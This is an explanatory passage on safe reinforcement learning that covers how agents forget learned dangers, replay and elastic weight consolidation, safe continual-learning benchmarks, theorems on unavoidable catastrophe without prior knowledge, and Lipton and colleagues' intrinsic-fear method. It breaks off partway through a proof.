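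These results are again about skills. For a danger, the penalty has an odd side effect, because it pulls the current policy towards whichever policy produced the data. If the buffer contains a visit on which the delivery robot turned back at the top step, the designer wants this pull. But if it contains a fall, the penalty pulls the robot towards the policy that took it over the edge. Suppose that policy chose "forward" with probability 0.9. A current policy that chooses it with probability 0.01 incurs a penalty of about 3.8, while one that still chooses it with probability 0.9 incurs none.

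The rest of the training objective counteracts the penalty, since it includes the −100 reward for the fall. Rolnick and colleagues also multiplied the penalty by only 0.01, so the agent should normally still learn to avoid the fall. They expect the penalty to become more useful as better policies fill more of the buffer. That seems right for a skill that the agent keeps practising, but for a place it has stopped visiting, the buffer may still contain mostly old mistakes.

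### Replaying catastrophes on purpose

Lipton and colleagues tried to make up for the rarity of catastrophes in training by sampling them more often, but found no improvement over the ordinary DQN on their toy problems. They mention the result only in passing, so it is weak evidence against the idea in general. A plausible explanation is that replaying a catastrophe, like experiencing it, teaches the agent little about the steps before the last one. In Cart-Pole, they observed that five moves before the end is already too late to save the pole. They concluded that the agent needs some notion of a danger zone, and their own method keeps a separate store of the states leading up to each catastrophe.

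Oversampling a dangerous experience reminds the agent of the danger, but it also makes the danger seem more likely. Suppose a shortcut gives the robot a reward of +10 on 99 trips out of 100 and −100 on the other. The average is +8.9. If the robot replays the bad trip twenty times as often as each of the others, the average it learns from is −8.5, and it stops using the shortcut. *Replay For Safety* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) showed that a suitably biased choice of memories can produce a safe policy in Q-learning with a table, where forgetting isn't an issue. However, the agent's estimates then no longer describe the environment it is in, so somebody has to decide how much distortion is appropriate.

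PPO learns only from fresh data, so it can't make much use of old transitions. In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, Ferguson and Law (2018) used PPO to train a simulated car to drive to a target while avoiding walls and another vehicle. The car still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps, and they suspected that it was forgetting about crashes as crashes became rarer. Their method, *catastrophe replay*, saved the starting state of every episode that ended badly and randomly started some later episodes from those states, so the car met the same danger again under its current policy.

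The car became more cautious, and its value estimates changed noticeably, but its average reward per episode did not rise. Judging whether catastrophe replay made it safer would require the crash rate, because cars with different crash rates can earn the same average reward. A crash scored −1 and an arrival +1. Ignoring smaller penalties, a car that arrives on 85% of trips and crashes on the other 15% averages 0.70. A car that arrives on 75%, crashes on 5% and does neither on the remaining 20% also averages 0.70, with a third as many crashes. The method works by letting the agent crash more often during training, so it should be used in a simulator.

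### Elastic weight consolidation

Weight protection doesn't require the agent to keep the old data. The best-known version is *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After the network has learned task A, it trains on task B with an extra penalty:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

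L_B is the ordinary training loss on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. The constant λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value.

Fᵢ, the *Fisher information*, is the stiffness of the spring. To estimate it for a policy, we run the trained agent on task A and measure how much the log-probability of each action it takes would change if weight i changed slightly. We then average the squares of these sensitivities. A large Fᵢ means that even a small change in the weight would alter what the agent does on task A. If Fᵢ is close to zero, training on task B can change the weight freely.

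EWC worked well in its first test on reinforcement learning. Agents played ten Atari games in alternating blocks, and each game added 1 to the total score if the agent reached human level. Ordinary agents never scored above 1 out of 10, while agents with EWC learned to play several games. They also had other help, including a separate short-term buffer and a few reserved weights for each game.

Later results for EWC are less encouraging. Rolnick and colleagues found that CLEAR did significantly better than EWC on a sequence of Atari games. In the parking study, PPO's success rate on earlier tasks dropped by an average of 90 percentage points by the end of the sequence, and by 76 points with the best EWC setting the experimenters tried. Strengthening EWC's penalty on changing weights didn't help, and seemed to make new tasks harder to learn.

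EWC may also fail to preserve an aversion even where it preserves a skill. It computes its Fisher terms from the states that the trained agent visits. A robot that has learned to avoid the stairs supplies no data from the top step, so EWC barely penalizes changes to weights that matter only there. A designer could avoid this by computing the terms on a stored set of dangerous states, but this brings back the need to keep old data.

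EWC also treats each weight separately. In the earlier example with twenty visual features, only the sum of the weights mattered. EWC pulls every weight back towards −5, its value after the falls. It doesn't lower the weight for the dark line to make up for a rise in the other nineteen, so the estimate for the top step stays exactly 5 below the estimate for an ordinary corridor. If the springs are weak, both estimates rise and the robot stops avoiding the stairs. If they are stiff, both stay low and the robot undervalues corridors. A real network has many more weights, and so more ways to keep the estimate for the top step low while the estimate for corridors rises, but EWC makes the same approximation.

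Finally, EWC requires a signal that a task has ended, because that is when it records θ* and computes the Fisher terms. The delivery robot forgets the stairs in the middle of a single task, with no task boundary to trigger these steps.

### Damaged robots with a speed limit

Helping an agent retain a skill may also preserve or encourage unsafe behaviour. In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) trained simulated robots that earned reward for running but had to stay below a speed limit. An agent trained with PPO and EWC ignored the limit and ran as fast as it could. An agent trained with CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which chooses each update to keep expected violations below a threshold, mostly respected the limit but forgot how to run well after the robot's body changed.

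The same group extended the comparison to eight algorithms in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. A two-legged "half-cheetah" robot with a speed limit of about 3.2 metres per second went through eight phases of a million steps each: intact, back leg missing, intact, front leg missing, back leg missing, intact, front leg missing, intact. A four-legged "ant" with a speed limit of about 2.6 metres per second went through the same sequence, but lost two legs at a time.

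Two of the algorithms were new combinations of EWC with a safety signal. The *cost* C of a step was 1 if the robot exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise.

- **Safe EWC** subtracts the cost from the reward, so that the agent learns from r − 5C, and then applies ordinary EWC. Coursey and colleagues had chosen the factor 5 by dividing the highest reward that PPO with EWC reached by its highest cost.
- **CF-EWC** (Cost-Fisher EWC) leaves the reward alone and changes the stiffness of the springs. It divides each sample's contribution to the Fisher term by 1 + C, so weights that mattered mainly during violations are freer to change.

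The replay agent was PPO with a long-term and a short-term buffer, loosely modelled on CLEAR. The table gives averages over five runs on the half-cheetah. "Forgetting" is the reward lost between leaving a task and returning to it, as a fraction of the range over which the reward had improved. "Cost" is the total cost in training per visit to a task.

| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
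| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| PPO + EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| PPO + experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 |

EWC alone had no effect on forgetting here and little effect on safety cost. The replay agent appears to have remembered best and rarely broken the speed limit, but it barely learned to run, so it had little chance of going too fast. It ran out of memory on the other two benchmarks.

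Safe EWC had the best combination of low cost and low forgetting. Its cost advantage over CPO is uncertain on the half-cheetah, where the standard deviation of its cost (452) was larger than the average. The advantage is clearer on the ant, where Safe EWC's cost was 312 and CPO's was 886. CPPO-PID, a safety method that adjusts the weight of its penalty as violations rise and fall, forgot less than CPO. Its forgetting score on the half-cheetah was 0.242, the same as plain PPO's.

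CF-EWC violated the limit nearly as often as PPO on the half-cheetah and more often on the ant. It makes violations easier to unlearn, but the agent has no incentive to unlearn them, because going faster still increases its reward. Almost all of Safe EWC's improvement in safety over PPO with EWC therefore seems to come from the changed reward. One variant added the cost to the training loss instead, and its results matched those of PPO with EWC to the last digit, as one would expect if the added term had no effect. A recorded cost is a fixed number, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the direction in which training moves the weights.

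### The coffee mug

In the third benchmark, a robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, with two million steps for each task, and then repeat all three. A coffee mug stood in the way, and the cost was its tilt in degrees.

| Method | Task success | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO + EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
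| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

Safe EWC kept the mug safe largely because it failed at the task. Its low forgetting score means little, because it succeeded only 14% of the time and so had little to forget. The factor of 5 may have been wrong for this benchmark. A tilted mug can count for up to 90 per step, while the robots' violations count for 1, so the same factor produces a much harsher penalty. But CPPO-PID adjusts its penalty automatically, and it succeeded only 1% of the time.

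A more basic problem with using the forgetting score to measure safety is that it records lost reward on the running robots and lost task success on the arm, but not whether the agent has forgotten its constraints. A half-cheetah that had forgotten only the speed limit when it returned to a task would run faster and earn more reward, so its forgetting score would be negative, which normally indicates improvement.

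The costs do show agents losing constraints. When the arm switched from the faucet to the button, CPO's cost rose sharply, although the rule about the mug had not changed. It rose sharply again the second time the arm switched to the button, even though CPO had already trained on that task. Safe EWC avoided these spikes.

The benchmark's assumptions also make it easier than the problem of avoiding catastrophes. Task changes are abrupt, and the agents are told when they happen. The constraints are *soft*, meaning that the agent should keep violations low on average. That may be adequate for obeying a speed limit, but not for avoiding a fall down a staircase. The paper leaves *hard* constraints, which the agent must never violate, as an open problem.

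### Testing whether the agent still avoids the danger

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) directly measured whether agents stayed safe on an old task after training on a new one. The agents learned to cross a frozen lake, a 4-by-4 grid with holes in the ice, and then trained on a lake with the holes in different places. The experimenters then returned them to the first lake and checked whether they still avoided its holes.

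| Retraining method | Safe choices next to old holes | Safe crossings of the old lake |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 88% | 10% |
| PPO + EWC | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

All three succeeded every time on the new lake, so their performance there would not have revealed the difference. The two columns also show that an agent can fail after forgetting only a little. With PPO, the agent still chose safely in 88% of the states next to a hole, but one wrong choice on its usual route was enough to make the crossing fail. In a second small world, where agents had to avoid poisoned apples, those trained with PPO and EWC again stopped choosing safely in some states, but none of those states were on the routes they took.

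SafeAdapt starts from a list of every state in which some action is unsafe. Before retraining, it computes a range for each weight. Any network whose weights are all within these ranges ranks a safe action highest in every listed state. After each update, SafeAdapt moves any weight that has left its range back to the boundary. EWC only penalizes changes to the weights, so a strong enough new reward can outweigh the penalty, whereas SafeAdapt's limits hold regardless of the reward.

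To check a state, the method adds up the probabilities of the safe actions. If three of the four actions are safe and their total is more than 75%, at least one of them has a probability above 25%. The unsafe action has less than 25%, so it can't be the agent's most probable action. The guarantee covers only an agent that always takes its most probable action, because an agent that samples its actions could still pick the unsafe one.

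SafeAdapt requires a lot of prior knowledge. Someone must be able to say which actions are unsafe in every state, the number of states must be finite, and the agent must already be safe on the old task before retraining starts. The permitted ranges may not contain a policy that does well on the new task, and on an 8-by-8 lake SafeAdapt did somewhat worse on the new task than the other methods. The guarantee also covers only the old holes, so the agent still had to learn about the new ones by falling in.

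## Can an agent avoid catastrophe without any prior knowledge?

A better memory doesn't help an agent avoid a danger it has never encountered, such as the new holes in SafeAdapt's second lake. To avoid its first catastrophe, an agent needs some information that links the danger to what it already knows, and several proofs show that this holds for every learning rule.

### Two identical doors

Suppose the delivery robot comes to two identical doors on its first day. One leads to the parcel room and the other to an open lift shaft. Whatever rule the robot follows, it picks the left door with some probability p. It therefore falls with probability p if the shaft is on the left, and with probability 1 − p in a mirror-image building. The robot's inputs are the same in both buildings, so p is too, and the risk is at least 50% in at least one of them. The robot can't learn to avoid the shaft in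 time, because its first evidence about the doors is the fall itself. If a coin toss decided which door led to the shaft at each of ten such pairs, the robot would get past all ten with a probability of 1 in 1,024, whatever rule it followed.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In their version, one action leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). An untried action might lead to either, so the agent risks Hell by trying it and risks missing Heaven by ignoring it.

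An agent can rely on standing still to avoid catastrophe only if it has prior knowledge that standing still is safe (it isn't for a car on a motorway). Even then, caution can reduce performance. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) considers an agent that starts with a set of safe actions and can never verify that any other action is safe. If every action in the set is worse than the best action by at least some amount c, an agent that takes only actions it knows are safe loses at least c in every round, however long it learns.

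In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) likewise point out that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable.

### How standard guarantees remove the problem

Most theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assuming an ergodic environment, which contains no traps. Papers on safe exploration usually use "ergodic" to mean that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Bartlett and Tewari's *REGAL* (2012) calls such an environment *communicating*, and calls it *ergodic* only if the agent can do this under every policy. An office is not ergodic in this stricter sense, because a robot that always turns left may never reach the lifts.

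The assumption puts a limit on the cost of a mistake. The *diameter* D of an environment is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect, if the agent takes the quickest route. *Regret* is the reward that the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. For a communicating environment with S states and A actions, Bartlett and Tewari cite an algorithm whose regret after T steps grows no faster than

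D · S · √(A · T)

apart from logarithmic factors. The total keeps growing, but the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Suppose each step earns the robot at most 1, and a technician needs 5,000 steps on average to put a fallen robot back on its floor. Then 100 falls cost at most about 500,000, which is only 0.05% of what the robot could earn in a billion steps. The robot can afford to try everything. If the fall destroys the robot, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

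Other guarantees rely on resets or on the assumption that no single reward can be too negative. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, although most physical systems would break before they had explored much. For example, a robot helicopter can't recover by itself from a crash.

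They replace the assumption with a requirement that the agent itself remain able to return home. If somebody recalls it at a random moment, it must have a single return policy that gets it home with at least a chosen probability across the environments it considers possible. Knowing that a way back exists isn't enough. Suppose the robot enters a yard with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit. Even if it is certain that one exit is safe, it is in danger if it doesn't know which one.

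### Curiosity and the cat

Low regret is a demanding goal because it compares the agent with one that never made a mistake. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a much weaker goal. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment in some large class, it eventually does as well as possible from whatever position it has reached. The usual class is all *computable* environments, which are those a computer program could simulate, using random numbers if needed.

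Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best achievable to shrink to zero. The weak version requires this only of the average gap over the agent's lifetime, so the agent can keep making bad mistakes as long as they become rare.

An agent can satisfy both versions even after a disaster. A robot lying broken at the bottom of a lift shaft meets the goal because no policy could now earn it any reward. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent would count as optimal even if it had deliberately entered a "hell" from which it couldn't escape.

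Cohen and colleagues proved that even this lenient goal is incompatible with staying safe. They make only one assumption, called *No Heaven*, which is that the agent's expected future reward, scaled to the same 0-to-1 range as individual rewards, never approaches 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not almost all the time from some point on.

The main step in the proof is that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything. Suppose a robot has rammed a certain locked door nine times, gained nothing, and never does it again. A second world could behave exactly like the real one until the robot rams the door a tenth time, after which every reward is 1. A program could generate this world, so an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually act optimally there too. But the robot sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in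 both and never rams the door again. In the second world, one more attempt would earn it a reward of 1 forever, and by the No Heaven assumption it gets less from what it does instead, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

The same argument applies to every later attempt. It also applies to any finite plan that a program could specify, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent therefore carries out every such plan infinitely often.

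Some of these plans are fatal. If the agent keeps facing a situation in which some plan has at least probability ε of destroying it, its chance of surviving n attempts at such plans is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, this bound is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000, and it approaches zero as n goes to infinity.

The theorem covers any event, good or bad. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes *inaccessible*. An event becomes inaccessible when there are no more recurring, recognisable situations in which a fixed plan would cause it with at least some fixed probability. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. For them, the event either happens or stops being accessible in any situation that takes up a lasting share of the agent's time.

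Applied to the event "the agent is destroyed", the theorem implies that the agent ends up destroyed or *incapacitated*, which Cohen and colleagues use to mean unable to cause its own destruction. The word doesn't suit every agent, since a chess program that can't destroy itself has lost nothing. But a person or an autopilot that could no longer do anything fatal would have lost many other abilities too. Cohen and colleagues point out that psychiatric hospitals have reason to restrict even pens. For the delivery robot, incapacitation could be as mild as a locked gate in front of the stairs or as severe as broken wheels.

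Agents of this kind exist, at least in theory. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, under ordinary ways of discounting future rewards. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, then constructed an agent, Inq, that succeeds by exploring at random. It explores more when it expects to learn more about its environment. Its probability of exploring approaches zero, but slowly enough that it never stops exploring.

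The theorem doesn't predict when the destruction will happen. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t, for example, explores forever, but only about 14 times in its first million steps. If each exploration carried a 1% risk, the agent would have a 50% chance of being destroyed within 69 explorations, which would take roughly 10³⁰ steps. But if it explored the lift shaft first, it would be destroyed at once.

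The theorem does not apply to an agent that isn't asymptotically optimal. AIXI, an idealised agent that uses Bayes' rule to weigh all computable environments, may eventually stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either gives 0 forever or switches from 0 to 1 permanently at some unknown step. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt would then be worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 it can get safely, so it stops trying. It may be missing much more reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable.

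### Ten thousand coin tosses

Even an agent that doesn't explore forever can end in catastrophe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues prove a result about agents that face many small risks and can ask a mentor only occasionally. In their setting, each input is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent chooses between two actions, and the payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent never observes payoffs and learns only from the mentor, whose policy is perfectly safe.

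According to their Theorem 4.1, if the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking fraction of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of steps T grows. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. A regret close to 1 means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a world where the mentor is certain to avoid one.

To prove it, they divide the inputs into f equal sections and toss a coin for each one to decide which action is safe there. The safe action has a payoff of 1. The other action has a payoff of

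1 − L · (distance from the input to the nearest section boundary)

The constant L limits how fast the payoff can change between neighbouring inputs. Both actions are perfectly safe at every boundary between sections, so the safe action can switch there without a jump in the payoff. The agent therefore cannot use the mentor's answer in one section to infer the safe action in the next.

Take a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1. No section is wider than 0.0001, so the wrong action never carries a risk of more than 1 in 20,000. On average, its risk is half of that, or 1 in 40,000. An agent that never asks is wrong about half the time, which makes its average risk 1 in 80,000 per step. Over a million steps, these risks add up to 12.5, and the agent's chance of survival is about

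e^(−12.5) ≈ 0.000004

or one in 270,000. The mentor's policy would have survived with certainty. The agent also gets almost no warning, since even the worst mistake turns out fine 19,999 times out of 20,000.

An agent that knew where the sections began could stay safe by asking one question in each, for a total of 10,000 questions, or 1% of its steps. If the world had 20,000 sections, though, an agent limited to 10,000 questions would have to guess in at least half of them, and its chance of survival would be about 4%.

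The proof needs enough sections that the agent can't ask about all of them, but few enough that the risks still matter. If there were as many sections as steps, even an agent that was wrong every time would survive with a probability of at least about 61%. A suitable number of sections always exists if the questions become rarer as T grows.

### Do these proofs apply to real agents?

One objection is that the class of all computable environments is far too wide. The designer of a delivery robot, for example, doesn't need to allow for a world in which the tenth collision with a door brings everlasting reward. Lattimore and Hutter chose this class because, if the laws of physics are computable, it is the largest class worth considering. Cohen and colleagues add that a result about small, simple environments might give readers the impression that progress in AI would remove the problem.

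Still, the objection is right that designers can rule out such worlds, or give them very little weight, as AIXI does. The theorem is best read as an argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal, rather than a prediction about any particular robot. It also shows why ruling out worlds matters. An agent that treats some possibilities as not worth testing is relying on prior knowledge, even if its designer doesn't think of it that way.

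Another objection, that worst cases may be unrepresentative, applies only partly to Theorem 4.1. The proof averages over random coin tosses, so the agent fails in nearly all worlds of the kind described, not just in one designed to defeat it. But these worlds are strange in that 10,000 sections allow 2^10,000 possible safe policies, with no pattern connecting them. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can avoid catastrophe with few questions if the mentor's policy comes from a sufficiently simple class that the agent knows. The theorem therefore shows that a guarantee needs some restriction on what the world may be like, but it doesn't estimate how often real agents fail.

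The most serious objection is that real dangers resemble one another, so a robot that has seen one staircase can be cautious near the next. Moldovan and Abbeel consider this kind of inference essential to safe exploration, because the agent must learn about states before it visits them. An agent that treats every state as unrelated to the others can't learn anything about the ground ahead from seeing a cliff in the distance.

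Resemblance alone is not enough, though, since payoffs in Theorem 4.1 already change gradually from one input to the next and the agent still fails. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) examines what resemblance can achieve without a mentor. The agent has a policy that works well on familiar inputs. At each step it either *commits* to that policy or *abstains*, which always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Similar inputs bring similar rewards, with the reward changing by at most L per unit of distance.

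Two proven limits apply to an agent without prior knowledge. An agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. And if every input is at distance T from the familiar one, no agent can do well over T steps. Committing might earn 1 each time or lose nearly L · T, and the agent cannot safely find out which. It may miss a total reward of T if it never commits, but committing even once may lose about as much in a single step.

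Between these extremes, a cautious agent can avoid catastrophe. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains whenever the input is further than ln T from the familiar one. For T = 1 million steps, that distance is about 14, so with L = 1 the loss from a single mistake is at most about 14. Within that distance, the algorithm divides the inputs into small cells and commits in each cell until evidence shows that committing there is harmful. If the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the average loss per step shrinks to zero.

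The improvement can be very slow. If n numbers describe an input, the part of the regret bound from learning within the trusted region grows like T^((n+1)/(n+2)), apart from logarithmic factors. For n = 1, that is T^(2/3). For an 84-by-84 image with one number per pixel, the exponent is 7,057/7,058, so the bound is almost the same as for an agent that doesn't learn. The agent would need a much more compact description of what it sees, in which dangerous situations still lie close together.

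Liaw and Plaut's agent also starts with a good deal of knowledge. It knows that abstaining is safe, which inputs are familiar, that committing is beneficial on those inputs, and how quickly rewards can change. That rate is hard to know near a sudden drop like the one in Adventure Seeker. Resemblance between dangers can make safe learning possible only if the agent already has a suitable way to measure it.

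### What the agent could know in advance

Designers can supply the missing knowledge in several forms, which the table lists in approximate order of how much they require. The order is approximate because a simulator can produce a safe starting policy, and a mentor requires less knowledge beforehand but more work later.

| Prior knowledge | What someone must supply | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
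| Recognising a catastrophe after the fact | A label for each catastrophe that happens | Doesn't prevent the first one |
| A safe starting policy | A policy that avoids catastrophe, even if it performs poorly | The agent may be unable to improve on it safely |
| A simulator | A model of the environment and a limit on its errors | Protects only if the errors stay within the limit |
| A full safety specification | A rule that identifies all unsafe behaviour | Somebody must know every danger in advance |
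| A mentor | A supervisor with a safe policy, available when needed | The agent must recognise when to ask |

An agent that recognizes catastrophes only after they happen can at best repeat them less often. The fear model of Lipton and colleagues, for example, learns from catastrophes that have already happened. Designers who rely on such examples need a safe way to collect them. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) describes a method in which the agent first acts at random, and each episode ends if the agent violates a constraint. Before the main training begins, a model learns from these data how each action affects a safety signal. The justification is that many industrial systems have a conservative backup controller that takes over when a warning appears. In such a system, a violation during data collection need not be a disaster.

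**A safe starting policy** gives the agent something to fall back on. García and Fernández's algorithm, PI-SRL, first imitates a safe but mediocre policy and stores the states it visits. It then adds small random changes to the actions. If the current state is further than a set distance from every stored state, the algorithm treats it as risky and returns control to the original policy. García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and running a simulated business. The size of the random changes determines the risk. With no changes, the agent is as safe as the original policy but never improves on it.

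Many proofs in this area also require the starting policy to be safer than necessary. Suppose a robot may do at most 3 euros of damage a day on average, its starting policy does 2, and the worst possible policy does 102. The robot can then explore without restriction on one day in a hundred, because even if it follows the worst policy that day, the average is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 102 = 3. This works for scratched furniture but not for catastrophes, because if the possible damage has no upper limit, even one day of unrestricted exploration could push the average above 3 euros.

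**A simulator** lets the agent make its early mistakes harmlessly, but the agent's designers must know how wrong the simulator can be. SOOPER, an algorithm Wendl, As and colleagues present in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), makes this requirement explicit. It starts from a conservative policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, that is safe in every environment consistent with a stated margin of error. Before each action, SOOPER adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost from taking the action and then switching to the conservative policy. If the total reaches the safety budget, the conservative policy takes over immediately.

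Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within its budget in every episode of training. The proof assumes, among other things, that the environment changes smoothly at a known maximum rate and that the agent's estimates of its own uncertainty are reliable. The budget limits expected cost, so individual accidents can still happen. If the simulator allows for floors up to 20% more slippery than usual, the guarantee doesn't cover a floor that is twice as slippery.

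An agent with a **full safety specification**, such as SafeAdapt's list of unsafe actions for every state, doesn't need to learn what is dangerous. But even a complete list of states and actions may not be enough. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a small environment in which the same action in the same state is part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one, depending on what the agent does afterwards and how often. Crossing an icy yard once may be an acceptable risk, while crossing it every day makes a fall almost certain. In such cases, the specification has to cover whole policies rather than single actions.

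A mentor can show the agent what to do even if nobody has listed all the dangers beforehand. Theorem 4.1 shows that a mentor alone doesn't help if the agent asks too rarely and the mentor's answers follow no pattern it can learn. Liaw and Plaut add that as AI systems multiply, there may not be a human supervisor for each one, so an agent may have to stay safe on its own until help arrives.

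## How does a learned fear of known catastrophes change what the agent learns?

Lipton and colleagues designed *intrinsic fear* to counter the Sisyphean curse. The method trains a second network to predict whether a catastrophe is close, and lowers the value of any step that leads towards one. It is called "intrinsic" because the penalty comes from the agent's own software, not from the environment. The method relies on recognising a catastrophe after it has happened, which takes less prior knowledge than almost any other safeguard, and assumes that a good policy rarely goes near one.

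### Two networks and two extra buffers

The agent keeps its ordinary DQN and replay buffer. It also has a *fear model* F, a classifier with the same architecture as the DQN except that it outputs a single number between 0 and 1. The designer supplies a *catastrophe detector*, a function that returns 1 in a catastrophic state and 0 otherwise. For the delivery robot, a sensor that registers a fall would be enough.

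When the detector returns 1, the software puts the last k states before the catastrophe into a danger buffer and all the earlier states from that episode into a safe buffer. The number k is the *fear radius*. If the robot falls after 200 steps and the radius is 5, the danger buffer gains 5 states and the safe buffer gains 195. If the episode is shorter than the radius, all its states go into the danger buffer.

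After each step, both networks get one update. The fear model trains on a batch that comes half from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0. The DQN trains on a batch from the replay buffer as usual, but its target for a step from s to s′ is now

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

The *fear factor* λ sets the size of the penalty. If the episode ends at s′, the target is r − λ. Lipton and colleagues leave discounting out of the formula, but the example below uses a discount factor of 0.99.

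In the game Adventure Seeker, a player earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill, but dies if it steps over the top. In this example, the player is at 0.96, and the DQN no longer predicts the danger at the edge, so it assigns higher values to higher positions. Lipton and colleagues used this reward and λ = 40 in the game, but the other numbers here are made up.

| | Step right, to 0.97 | Step left, to 0.95 |
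|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Best estimated value at the next position | 92 | 90 |
| Ordinary target | 92.04 | 90.06 |
| Fear at the next position | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Target with fear | 72.04 | 86.06 |

Suppose the current estimates are 92.0 for right and 90.1 for left, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target. One update lowers them to 90.0 and 89.7. A second lowers them to 88.2 and 89.3, so the player now turns back.

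The fear factor λ rises linearly from 0 to its full value, over 1,000 steps in Adventure Seeker and a million in Cart-Pole. Lipton and colleagues report that training was more stable this way. The likely reason is that an untrained fear model outputs about 0.5 for every state. With λ at 40, the agent would then receive a penalty of 20 and a reward of at most 1 on every step. A fall would bring a single penalty of 40, so the best policy would be to jump off the hill as soon as possible.

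### Why fear can break the cycle

The algorithm never removes states from the danger buffer, and it draws half of every fear-model batch from that buffer. The fear model therefore keeps training on old dangers at the same rate even after the agent has stopped visiting them.

The DQN can still forget as its estimates drift, and the robot may eventually head for the stairs again. But the penalty begins k steps before the fall, so the robot is penalized at the edge of the danger zone and can correct its estimates there, whereas a robot with an ordinary DQN has to fall to get the same correction.

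The fear penalty also reaches states that an ordinary penalty doesn't. In the earlier Q-learning example, the −100 for a fall never spread beyond the top step, but the fear model penalises entry into each of the last k cells directly. Because the software recomputes F whenever it samples an old transition, the penalty also applies to steps the robot took before its first fall.

This depends on the edge of the danger zone being far enough from the catastrophe. In Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius. Some agents balanced the pole for millions of steps after only a few hundred catastrophes, far fewer than the ordinary DQN had, but others did badly. In the bad runs, the fear model's output rose above 0.5 for exactly the last five moves, when nothing could save the pole. In the better runs, the output was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which probably gave the DQN more information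 about which states were mildly dangerous and which were nearly hopeless. They then set the radius to 20.

On many problems, the best radius was wider than prior knowledge suggested. However, a wider radius also labels more harmless states as dangerous. With a radius of 20, the delivery robot would learn to fear much of the corridor.

Drawing half of each batch from the danger buffer also means F is no longer a true probability. Suppose one stored state in 1,000 is a danger state, and the robot fell shortly after 1% of its stored visits to a doormat. Balanced batches multiply the odds of danger at the doormat by 999, from 1 to 99 to about 10 to 1, so a well-trained fear model outputs 0.91 there even though the risk is 1%. Oversampling catastrophes in a replay buffer produces the same distortion.

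### What the theorems guarantee

A designer might worry that an agent trained on altered rewards will learn the wrong policy. Theorem 1 limits how much reward it can lose. Let J(π) be the average reward per step of a policy π. (With discounting, J is 1 − γ times the expected discounted total, and "share of time" below has the matching weights.) All rewards are between 0 and 1. Let π* be an optimal policy for the original task, and suppose it spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone. Let π_F be a policy that is optimal once the fear penalty is included. Then

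J(π_F) ≥ J(π*) − λε

The proof takes three steps, and it assumes that F is zero outside the danger zone.

1. Run π* with the penalty switched on. At most a share ε of its steps incur a penalty, and each penalty is at most λ, so its penalised average is at least J(π*) − λε.
2. No policy has a higher penalised average than π_F, so the penalised average of π_F is at least that high too.
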